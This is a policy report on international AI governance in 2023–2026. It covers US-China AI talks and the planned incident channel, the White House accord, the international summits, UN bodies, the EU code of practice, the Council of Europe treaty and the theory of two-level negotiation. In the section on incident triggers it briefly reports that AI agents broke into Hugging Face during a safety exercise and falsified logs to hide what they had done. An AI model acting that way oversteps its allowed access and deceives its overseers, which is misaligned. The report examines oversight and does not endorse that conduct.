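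Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls the meeting a mismatch between American technical experts and Chinese political and foreign policy officials. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* says that Chinese technology agencies had only a supporting role and that Beijing seemed to treat the talks as another way to steady relations, like earlier talks on climate. According to Tech Times' *Trump and Xi Signal AI Safety Protocol Talks* (2026), Chris McGuire, who led US–China AI policy on Biden's National Security Council, said the Americans focused on safety while the Chinese focused on export controls.

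Six months later, at a summit in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments put this in their written accounts of the meeting. They probably gave up little by agreeing, because neither had shown any wish to let a machine launch its missiles.

They also left "control" undefined. If a president ordered a launch because an AI system wrongly reported incoming missiles, a human would still have made the decision, but on the basis of the system's error. The statement did not limit the use of AI in early warning or include any way to check what either country did.

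Biden left office two months later without holding a second round of the Geneva talks. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) finds it remarkable that the two leading powers went more than two years after May 2024 without another official AI dialogue.

### Back to talks in 2026

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, and he and Xi agreed to start a new government dialogue on AI. On the flight home he told reporters they had discussed "possibly working together for guardrails". When someone asked which guardrails, he replied, "the guardrails that we talk about all the time". A month earlier, Anthropic had declined to release its model Mythos Preview, which had found security flaws in every major operating system and web browser. According to Tech Times, this helped put AI safety on the summit's agenda.

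McGuire doubted the new talks would go better than the old ones. He thought China's main aim was still to catch up and that it would not negotiate in good faith on shared risks. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, also had modest hopes for the first session. The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* reported that he expected the officials to try to settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

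Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the US side. The first session took place in September as part of the two countries' regular trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Trade officials have the authority to offer concessions in return for cooperation, such as lower tariffs or easier access to chips. But McGuire worried that China could make safety talks depend on concessions over chips.

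Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed a way for the two countries to notify each other and wanted "a shared vision of common goals, and common threats". He expected the forum to be called the U.S.-China AI Dialogue, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Xi, in lavish Trump summit, urges ‘human control’ over AI* (2026), but the Americans had renamed it by the end of the week.

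### Two accounts of one agreement

Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before his main meeting with Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is", that China did too, and that "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). Xi called for AI to remain under human control in his speech at the White House.

The two governments published separate accounts of what they had agreed. In the table, the American wording comes from the White House fact sheet quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The Chinese version comes from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), except for the last row, which draws on a foreign ministry statement in Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*

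| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| The forum | The two countries "established" a Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides agreed to establish a dialogue on AI |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November |
| Incidents | They agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel | They agreed to establish a communication channel |
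| The term "super intelligence" | Both leaders agreed to use it | China "respects the US side's wording" |

The two accounts agree on substance, and the difference between "established" and "agreed to establish" may be only a matter of translation. However, the White House announced an agreement on the name, while the Chinese foreign ministry acknowledged an American preference and continued to write "artificial intelligence". The name is a minor issue, but the two governments could also give different accounts of a more important term.

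Neither government listed the common goals or threats that Bessent had wanted. Trump also played down broader cooperation. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he said the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up".

In *習近平訪美｜華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, the Chinese scholar Li Yan (李) presents the agreement as a continuation of the talks Biden and Xi started. Li directs technology and cybersecurity research at a Chinese think tank on international relations. Li describes a prisoner's dilemma in which calls to slow down grow louder while everyone speeds up, because no country will pause alone. Li wants the two governments to warn each other of risks, report safety incidents and define forbidden conduct. They have agreed in principle to report incidents but have announced no list of forbidden conduct.

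### What would set off an alert?

The incident channel is the most practical of the September terms, but the governments have published almost nothing about how it would work. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to tell the other. Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, said the channel's usefulness would depend on who staffed it and how much each government cared about it.

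Some commentators have compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which was actually a teleprinter link. Washington and Moscow set it up in June 1963 with a memorandum that specified the cable route, a backup radio circuit and the equipment at each end. Each government also promised to deliver messages promptly to its leader. In 1971 they added rules on what to report, including any accidental or unauthorised incident that might involve a nuclear detonation and create a risk of war. China and the United States have agreed to a link but have published no equivalent of the memorandum or the 1971 rules.

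Triolo told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other online resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings thought the two sides would focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

These triggers could lead to different outcomes in the same case. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs. Triolo's trigger might have required Washington to tell Beijing, even if no Chinese system was affected, but Chan's might not have, because the agents didn't shut down a hospital or do anything comparable.

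Triolo argued that each government would first have to require its own AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other. He suggested that technical staff could run the channel from existing AI safety institutes or from new regulators. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, said that news of an incident involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders.

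A government might have good reason not to send an alert, because a useful one could reveal what a leading laboratory's models can do and where its security is weak. Triolo thought the channel's survival would depend on how well the two sides protected such information. They would also need a way to judge each other's honesty, because a government that had launched an AI-assisted attack could use the channel to call it an accident. The recipient would then want evidence, which would require the sender to reveal still more about its systems.

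### Who agreed to what in Shenzhen?

On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practice in the next stage on testing advanced models before release and on keeping human judgment in command, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was more specific than anything in the September texts. He also said the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue.

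It isn't clear whether the promised November round of the AI dialogue took place. Trump and Xi met for about an hour on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its chip controls. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which relies on Xinhua's account, mentions no separate session of the dialogue. It reports that Xi urged both countries to strengthen communication on AI's safety risks and keep the technology under human control.

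Xi's reported remarks did not mention military decisions. The promise to keep humans involved in such decisions comes from Bessent's interview with the American television channel CNBC the next day. The Straits Times reported that the Chinese readout included a pledge of greater cooperation on AI. That is too general to confirm Bessent's version, but it doesn't contradict him either, because governments often leave things out of readouts. For now it is safest to treat the military understanding as an American report of a private conversation.

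If Bessent is right, the understanding covers more than the Lima statement, which was limited to nuclear weapons. But it is weaker in other ways. Both governments put the Lima statement in writing, and it called for human control, whereas Bessent spoke of human involvement. An officer who has twenty seconds to approve a target chosen by a machine is involved in the decision but has little control over it.

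The effect of the understanding depends on which of Bessent's phrases one takes literally. Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. Requiring humans to take part in every military decision would probably be stricter than this policy, but a rule only against beginning major operations without a human would change very little, since no armed force is known to start wars automatically.

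Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions humans must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations. The trend is towards more autonomy. In September, US Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones, as Frudd reported in *Bessent* (2026). Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June that would protect human accountability and judgment in the American armed forces, but Congress has not passed them.

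Trump said after the summit that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails" and that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes". He added that he would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Udinmwen (2026) reported in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the military understanding would work more than a week after the meeting. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the two leaders were due to meet again in December at the G20 summit in Miami.

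### Should Washington sign anything?

The R Street Institute, a Washington think tank that favours free markets and limited government, advises the United States to talk to China about AI but sign nothing. The Trump administration has more or less done that so far. The September and November understandings exist only in separate statements and interviews, and neither leader has signed a joint text on AI.

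The advice is reasonable for limits on development. If the US government could not check whether Chinese laboratories were obeying a limit, it might hold back its own companies for nothing. Talking carries less risk, and even McGuire told a panel that it could help each government understand the dangers and build some confidence. He also thought the modest September results might be close to the most that US-Chinese relations would currently allow.

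The objection to signing anything on AI is less convincing for the incident channel. Officials who receive an alert need to know whom to contact and what they may disclose, and they can't settle that during the emergency. A signed procedure would not oblige either country to slow down. In September the two governments agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, so anyone who objects to signing one on AI has to explain why AI is different.

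### The White House accord

On 29 September, four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It sets out four layers of control, including each company's internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump also said he would appoint someone to oversee the accord, the Associated Press reported.

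He called the accord "morally binding", according to the Indian business outlet NDTV Profit, but no court can enforce it. It sets no penalties and does not require the companies to publish their audits, so a company could keep a damning audit private and still claim to have complied.

Small differences in wording matter a great deal in a voluntary text. A company that says it "will" hire an outside auditor by a certain date has made a promise that anyone can later check. If it agrees only that companies "should" have outside auditors, it has endorsed a good practice without quite promising to follow it. Nobody can sue over either statement, so the main advantage of "will" is that journalists, investors and employees can point to a broken promise.

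The layers resemble the checks on large companies' financial accounts, which also depend on internal controls, outside auditors and a board committee. Those checks did not prevent the collapse of the energy company Enron in 2001. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, which gave the auditor a strong reason not to upset its client. Congress responded with a law that created a regulator for auditors, restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited, and made executives criminally liable for knowingly certifying false accounts. The accord has a similar structure to financial auditing, but no comparable law to enforce it.

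### Did companies keep their 2023 promises?

In July 2023, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, and nine more had joined by July 2024. They promised to test their systems before release with help from outside experts, protect unreleased model weights from theft, share information about risks, and report publicly on what their systems could and could not do.

| | 2023 commitments | 2026 accord |
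|---|---|---|
| Companies | 7 at first, later 16 | 6 |
| Main subject | Testing, security and public information | Controls, audits and board oversight |
| Outside checks | Testing by outside experts | An external auditor |
| Publication | Reports on capabilities and limits | No duty to publish audits |
| Penalties | None | None |

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang and colleagues used a detailed scoring scheme to grade all 16 companies on the eight commitments, based on what the companies had publicly disclosed. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half.

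The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights, averaging 17%, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. The other five therefore averaged about 54%. The promise matters because a rival or a criminal who stole the weights could run the model without any of its maker's safeguards.

The scores measure disclosure, and a company may protect its weights well without describing how. Some secrecy about security is sensible, but the public cannot tell whether a secretive company's security is strong or weak. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that companies show how they meet their promises and that future commitments be verifiable.

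An external auditor could improve on this by inspecting security measures that a company cannot safely describe in public, but most of the benefit would be lost if nobody outside the company learned the auditor's conclusion. Researchers who tried to score the 2026 accord the same way might find that the most important evidence was confidential. The companies could solve much of this problem by publishing a short verdict from the auditor and keeping the technical details private.

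### A first step towards law?

The accord can start working at once, which is the best argument for it. The European Union took more than three years to get its AI Act from proposal to entry into force, and the most important systems changed completely in that time. A chief executive who signs a voluntary accord can order staff to follow it the next morning. The signatories also run many of the leading laboratories, so they can make decisions that a diplomat or an outside expert could only recommend.

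Supporters can also argue that voluntary promises prepare the way for binding rules. The companies that made the 2023 commitments said they intended to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect. In October 2023, Biden issued an executive order that required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. In 2025, California passed a law that requires large frontier developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, with fines for violations. Many leading companies already wrote such plans voluntarily, so legislators could require a practice that the industry had shown to be possible.

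However, Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, less than 15 months after it was issued. A voluntary accord can also delay a law by letting politicians say the industry is already dealing with the problem. Which of these happens with the 2026 accord will depend partly on whether Congress wants to legislate, and the signatures do not commit Congress to anything.

### The missing promise to slow down

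Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked for more than audits in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September. He wrote that AI was starting to speed up its own development across the industry. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the companies coordinate on the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed to admitting the evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed on the need to pace development and promised to match that commitment, while Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote that "Dario is right", according to the news agency ANI.

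Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading American laboratories also called for "pacing the frontier", ThePrint reported. The accord signed on 29 September contains nothing on coordinating the pace of development, although the heads of three of its six companies had publicly supported the idea that month. Its external auditor is a modest version of Amodei's first proposal.

Disagreement among the signatories is one likely reason the text has no pacing clause. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had suggested in mid-September that the industry did not need to slow down together. If all six companies had to accept the same text, any of them could have blocked such a clause, much as a uniform inspection rule can be no stricter than the least willing government will accept. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI could have made a separate promise, but each would have risked losing business to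 Meta and Google.

American competition law is another obstacle. Rival companies that agree to delay their products can look much like a cartel, even if safety is their only motive. The government can protect some voluntary agreements from antitrust claims under the Defense Production Act, but the president or officials acting for him would have to want the agreement. Three days before he signed the accord, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes".

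## What have broad processes agreed on AI so far?

Broad processes have produced many declarations on AI, one treaty, and one set of detailed rules for the companies that build frontier models. Most of the declarations came from a series of summits that began in Britain in 2023. The treaty came from the Council of Europe, and the rules came from the European Union, which had already passed a law on AI. The United Nations has set up a scientific panel and a forum for discussion.

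### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

The British government hosted about 150 people at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a non-binding declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies, without China, backed plans for governments to test models before release. The summit also commissioned a scientific report on AI risks, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, which has since appeared in several editions.

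The most specific promises came from companies at the Seoul summit in May 2024. Sixteen of them, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, promised to publish the level of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. But each company would choose its own level, and some missed the deadline for publishing it. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said they would work on shared risk thresholds before the next summit. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement.

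France's AI Action Summit in February 2025 gave more attention to investment, jobs and public services. More than 1,000 people came from over 100 countries. About 60 countries, including China, endorsed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no risk thresholds. The United States and Britain refused to sign. The British government complained that the text contained too little about national security, while US Vice President JD Vance warned in his speech against excessive regulation.

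A year later in New Delhi, both countries endorsed a declaration, as did China and most other participants. It dealt mainly with access to AI, skills and economic growth, and everything in it was voluntary. Companies promised to share aggregated data on how people use AI and to improve the testing of models in more languages.

| Summit | Who endorsed the main government text | Major powers that did not | Most specific commitment |
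|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | None | Government testing before release, without China |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | 16 companies to set risk limits and hold back models that exceed them |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries | United States, Britain | An initial $400 million for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | About 90 countries and organisations | None | Sharing usage data and testing in more languages |

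Commitments on frontier model safety grew weaker as membership widened. This fits Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's argument that agreements with many members tend to require less of each one. But other things changed too. Trump returned to office between the Seoul and Paris summits, and the French and Indian hosts both wanted to attract investment. The United States also refused a text with about 60 supporters and then accepted one with about 90, so the number of other signatories can hardly have been its main concern.

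The early government texts were not very strong either. The strongest promise in the summit series came from 16 companies. They could have made it without a summit, but the summit gave them a deadline and an audience.

### What the UN created

In September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital policy in which they decided to create a scientific panel and a forum on AI governance. The General Assembly settled the details in August 2025 after several months of negotiation in New York, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel*.

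The UN General Assembly's resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) makes the Global Dialogue a "platform to discuss" cooperation for up to two days a year. Each Dialogue has two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, who write a summary afterwards. The co-chairs of the second Dialogue must also consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. They must take other groups' contributions into account, but the agreement will be between governments. By the definitions used for earlier treaties, those groups are consulted but don't share in the decision.

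The resolution also excludes military AI, so the Dialogue cannot address how far humans should control military decisions, a question Trump and Xi reportedly discussed in Shenzhen. Guterres pointed out the difficulty with this exclusion when he opened the Geneva meeting. Donmez reported him as saying that AI crosses the line between civilian and military uses because the same models and chips are now used on the battlefield.

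The UN selected the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates. No more than two members may share a nationality or affiliation. They serve for three years in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. Their annual report is supposed to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

When the General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the US delegate demanded a recorded vote and called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the list by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China, Russia and American allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, the Inquirer reported. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the Ukrainian delegate objected to a Russian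 nominee's links with a state-owned bank. The other 72 member states did not vote.

Less than six months earlier, the Assembly had adopted by consensus the resolution that created both bodies. At the UN, a resolution can pass by consensus without every government supporting it, as long as none calls for a vote.

The panel's first report, published in July, found that the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China about 15% (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026, *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*). This finding by the UN's own scientists is good evidence that any limit on development must include both governments. The panel's co-chairs, Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, declined to recommend policies because they thought this would politicise the evidence.

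### What governments said in Geneva

In September the co-chairs' summary lowered the July attendance figures for the first Dialogue to more than 3,000 participants and 163 national delegations, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*. More than 60 ministers and 1,000 organisations took part. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke in favour of AI adoption and economic growth.

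In the written submissions, governments put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first. A government without an AI industry may see little point in discussing limits on models it can neither build nor afford, and safety researchers may see little reason to spread a technology that its makers cannot control.

The governments' statements differed on human rights. EJIL: Talk! found no mention of human rights, dignity or freedom in the statements of Japan, Türkiye, or the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries. The EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to international human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the Group of 77 in the Assembly five months before. Its separate statement suggests that some members of the bloc care about human rights, which the joint statement didn't mention.

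Many governments asked for some coordination of rules, but they said very little about which forum should keep AI from threatening peace. They did share an interest in wider access to AI and in help with governing it. According to the EJIL: Talk! article, this theme is the most likely to produce commitments.

The co-chairs, the ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, found four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists:

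- AI can help development if governments weigh its benefits against its risks.
- Countries need investment and help to overcome divides in computing power, data and skills.
- Developers and governments must consider human rights, and the protection of children in particular, throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

The co-chairs could include human rights in the summary, although several delegations had not mentioned them, because no government had to approve the text. But Global Partners Digital's *UN AI Governance* notes that a summary nobody has negotiated carries less political weight. A government that dislikes part of it can say it never agreed to that part.

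Other participants had asked for much more than the four areas of convergence, none of which is a "red line", meaning a use of AI that no one should permit. In its written submission, *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance, a coalition of civil-society groups, asked the meeting to agree on definitions of red lines. After the meeting, five coalitions proposed a list in a joint report, the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026). The list included mass biometric surveillance, social scoring, and systems that significantly help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The coalitions also complained of few opportunities to engage directly with governments.

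Industry wanted a larger role too. The technology trade association CCIA (2026) asked for companies to take part "on equal footing with governments". Equal footing would help both campaigners and companies to be heard, but they would probably argue for opposite things.

The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) argues that the Dialogue's inclusiveness makes it legitimate but also makes substantive agreement harder. The ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and South Korea will co-chair the second Dialogue in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Any common understandings they secure will go to a review of the Global Digital Compact that September. The Assembly may then decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue.

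The United States and China have also gathered their own supporters. In June, 34 countries joined the United States in a statement that favours AI-driven growth. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed. Speakers at a workshop summarised by Tanner and colleagues noted that the organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and they saw no clear commitments in it.

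### Who belongs on a UN commission?

The sharpest argument about representation at the UN that summer was over the AI for Good Global Commission. Rwanda's president, Paul Kagame, Salesforce chief executive Marc Benioff, and Doreen Bogdan-Martin, head of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), took part in its launch. Its members include heads of state as well as Jack Clark of Anthropic and James Manyika of Google. Civil society, universities, and the US and Chinese governments have no seats.

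The critics argued in their open letter that state and corporate perspectives alone should not shape AI governance. Sonia Livingstone, a child-safety expert at the London School of Economics who signed it, told Stokel-Walker that civil-society groups are often the quickest to hear from people whom AI has harmed. Leaving these groups out therefore deprives the commission of information as well as goodwill. A commission of executives and presidents will hear a great deal about what AI can do for a country, but perhaps not much about people whose benefits an algorithm wrongly cut off.

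In the commission's defence, it cannot make rules. Its task is to widen access to technology for the 2.2 billion people who remain offline, which requires people with money and networks. The ITU modelled it on a broadband commission from 2010, but after 15 years of that commission's advocacy, about a quarter of the world's population is still offline.

### How the EU wrote its code

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, generally requires companies that offer general-purpose models in Europe to document how the models work, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training data. Makers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

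The Act covers all this in a few articles and leaves the details to a code of practice. The European Commission's AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, including Bengio, to lead four working groups and write the code. Nearly 1,000 participants took part, including companies, researchers, copyright holders and campaigners. Work started at the end of September 2024, and the experts published three drafts for comment before releasing the final text on 10 July 2025. Participants could criticise every draft but not vote on it.

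The result is far more specific than anything from the summits or the UN. The makers of the most capable models must examine four dangers in particular:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
- loss of human control over the model
- cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of people

For each danger, the company defines levels of risk in advance, tests the model, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must reduce the risk or hold the model back. It must usually bring in independent evaluators, and it must send the AI Office a report on the model. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days to report a major security breach such as the theft of model weights, and ten days to report a death. The United States and China have published nothing comparable for their incident channel.

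Even so, the code does not limit a model's capabilities. The company still decides which risks are acceptable, as in the Seoul commitments, but it now has to explain its decision to a regulator.

Participants did not have equal access to the experts. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that monitor lobbying, complained in April 2025 that model providers had privileged access through separate workshops with the chairs, while most other participants were limited to large online meetings and written comments. Some of this made practical sense, because the providers knew the most about their models and would have to follow the code. Chemical companies had a similar role in the talks on chemical weapons. But a drafter who hears one group's objections in detail and everyone else's in brief may give too much weight to the first group's.

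Some changes between drafts fit the critics' suspicions. The second draft listed large-scale discrimination among the risks companies must assess, and the third made assessing it optional. Lobbying may have caused the change, or the experts may have decided that other laws dealt with discrimination better. Organisations of authors, musicians and publishers were also unhappy with the final package, which they thought did little to protect their work.

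By early August 2025, 26 companies had signed the code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French developer Mistral. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. The first list of signatories included no major Chinese developer. Meta and xAI later signed the White House accord, which carries no penalties.

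A company that refuses to sign must still comply with the AI Act, but it gives up a straightforward way to show that it does. It has to show this by other means and can expect more questions. The Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On Meta's 2024 revenue of about $165 billion, 3% would be nearly $5 billion.

The Commission gained the power to impose these fines only on 2 August 2026, so there is little evidence yet of how firmly it will use that power. European governments can also change the law itself. That same summer, the EU postponed the Act's rules for high-risk uses of AI by 16 months.

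### A treaty with a choice about companies

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has 46 member states. Its committee on AI began negotiating a treaty in 2022 and finished in the spring of 2024. The EU and eleven non-member countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, also took part. Sixty-eight representatives of civil society, universities and industry had observer status.

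In January 2023 the committee handed the drafting to a group open only to potential parties to the treaty. The US delegation had reportedly asked for this to keep its negotiating positions from outsiders. Civil-society groups could still comment in the full sessions, but they no longer saw the states bargain over wording. That made it harder to find out which governments were weakening a clause and to pressure them at home.

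The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. The United States wanted it to apply to public authorities, and to let each country choose whether to extend it to business. The EU and many campaigners wanted it to cover both from the start. Under the final text, every party must apply the treaty to public authorities and to companies that act on their behalf. Each party must also "address" the risks from all other companies, but may do so either by applying the treaty's obligations to them or by taking "other appropriate measures". A government could argue that voluntary guidelines are appropriate measures.

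The treaty also excludes national defence, allows exemptions for national security, and mostly leaves out research on systems not yet in use. It contains principles such as transparency, equality and access to remedies, but no technical thresholds for frontier models. Parties will report to a conference of the other parties, which can discuss a poor record but cannot fine anyone.

The excluded groups might not have changed the result if they had stayed. As observers they had no vote, and the US government held its view on companies whether or not these groups were present. The compromise secured an American signature in September 2024, but a signature alone does not bind the United States to the treaty, and Trump took office four months later. Negotiators had a similar experience when they rewrote the Law of the Sea convention's mining rules for Washington.

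### Why does the EU code have so much more detail?

The table compares the four processes.

| Process | Participants | Time | Output | Legal force | Who stayed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI summits | From 28 countries and the EU to about 90 countries and organisations | Four summits in 27 months | Declarations and company promises | None | China did not sign in Seoul, nor the United States and Britain in Paris |
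| UN panel and Dialogue | 163 countries and over 1,000 organisations in Geneva | 22 months from decision to first Dialogue | A scientific report and a summary | None | No major power, but the United States objects to both bodies |
| EU code | Nearly 1,000 participants | 9 months | Detailed rules for model providers | Voluntary, but linked to enforceable duties | Meta, xAI in part, major Chinese developers |
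| Council of Europe treaty | 57 states and the EU, with 68 observers | About 2 years | General principles | Binding on states that ratify | China, Russia |

The EU process began with a legal mandate. Elected politicians and member governments had already decided that companies must assess serious risks, so the participants only had to work out how. In Geneva, governments were still discussing which subjects mattered most. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes the co-chairs' admission that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

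The EU also had thirteen appointed drafters, who could choose between conflicting comments and publish a text that many participants disliked. The co-chairs in Geneva had similar freedom, but only to describe a discussion. When the next co-chairs try to write a text that governments will accept as their own, each delegation will be able to object to the wording.

Finally, the EU can enforce its rules, which gave companies a reason to bargain over details. A vague code would have left them guessing how the Commission would interpret the Act. They also had little to gain by obstructing the talks, because the Act's duties applied without their consent and the Act let the Commission impose common rules if the code was late or inadequate. If the UN Dialogue fails to agree on anything, by contrast, every government and company can carry on as before.

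The Council of Europe treaty suggests that a mandate and drafters are not enough to produce specific rules. Its negotiators were clearly instructed to write a binding text, but they still produced general principles and let each state choose how to apply them to companies. The lack of an enforcer may explain only part of the difference from the EU's text, because the treaty's negotiators also needed sovereign states to agree, and the EU's experts did not.

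The code is weaker evidence for broad negotiation than its thousand participants make it seem, because they improved and contested a text that a small group wrote, under a law the EU's institutions had already passed. Similarly, the US government set the conditions for the ICANN transfer before the wider discussion began.

Copying the EU's method would probably not get the UN similar results. Governments gave the Dialogue a weak mandate because many did not want it to make rules. They could appoint a drafting team for the New York meeting fairly easily. But a body to enforce rules would need the support of the countries where the leading developers are based, and one of those countries has already objected to a panel that only writes reports.

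## Can the negotiators bind those outside the room?

Two presidents at a summit can promise a limit on AI development, but a legislature may refuse to approve it, a company may evade it, and the next president may drop it. The presidents often have less power over the people who must carry out their agreement than the EU has over companies, which it can fine for ignoring its rules.

### Two negotiations at once

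*Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) gives the standard account of this problem. It describes a leader who negotiates at two tables, with foreign governments at one and with legislators, officials and interest groups from home at the other. The leader's win-set is the set of agreements that the home side would approve. Two governments can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

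Putnam points out that ratification need not be democratic. In 1930, Japan's armed forces had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. A labour union can also defeat a loan agreement with the International Monetary Fund (IMF) by withholding the cooperation that an austerity programme needs. Those who ratify can only accept or reject the text, because any change reopens the talks with the other government.

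Suppose two countries negotiate a pause in training larger AI models. Country A is ahead and wants a short pause, while Country B wants time to catch up. A's legislature would approve 9 months at most. B's leadership insists on at least 6, since a shorter pause would not be worth admitting inspectors. The win-sets overlap between 6 and 9 months.

After an alarming accident, the two leaders agree to a 12-month pause, and A's legislature rejects the deal. The legislature can't change the term to 9 months itself, because B has not agreed to that. The leaders meet again and settle on 8 months, which the legislature approves. Then A's leading company announces that it will stop for only 4 months, because it has large debts and expects rivals to take its customers. If A's government has no legal power over the company, A can deliver only 4 months, and B has no reason to accept that. The government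 could pass a law to compel the company or pay it to wait another 4 months, but either would probably require the legislature's help.

Putnam calls this involuntary defection, because A's president wanted to keep the promise and couldn't. A government defects voluntarily when it breaks its word because it expects to gain. B may not be able to tell which has happened, and a president who has changed his mind has an incentive to blame the legislature.

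The leaders in the example could have avoided the first failure if they had known what A's legislature would accept. Putnam found that negotiators rarely have such knowledge. At the 1978 Bonn economic summit, the one he studied most closely, the negotiators were usually wrong about politics in each other's countries.

### The advantage of tied hands

A small win-set makes agreement less likely, but it can improve the terms for the side that has it. If A's legislature had declared in advance that it would accept at most 7 months, B would have had to settle for 6 or 7, and A would have got the short pause it wanted. If the legislature had set the limit at 5, there would have been no deal.

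Schelling noticed this paradox almost thirty years before Putnam, and American diplomats use it. During the Panama Canal negotiations of the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that 67 senators would have to accept the treaty. Putnam adds that a dictatorship's negotiators can't make this argument as convincingly. Xi, for example, could hardly convince Trump that China's parliament would block an inspection he wanted to accept.

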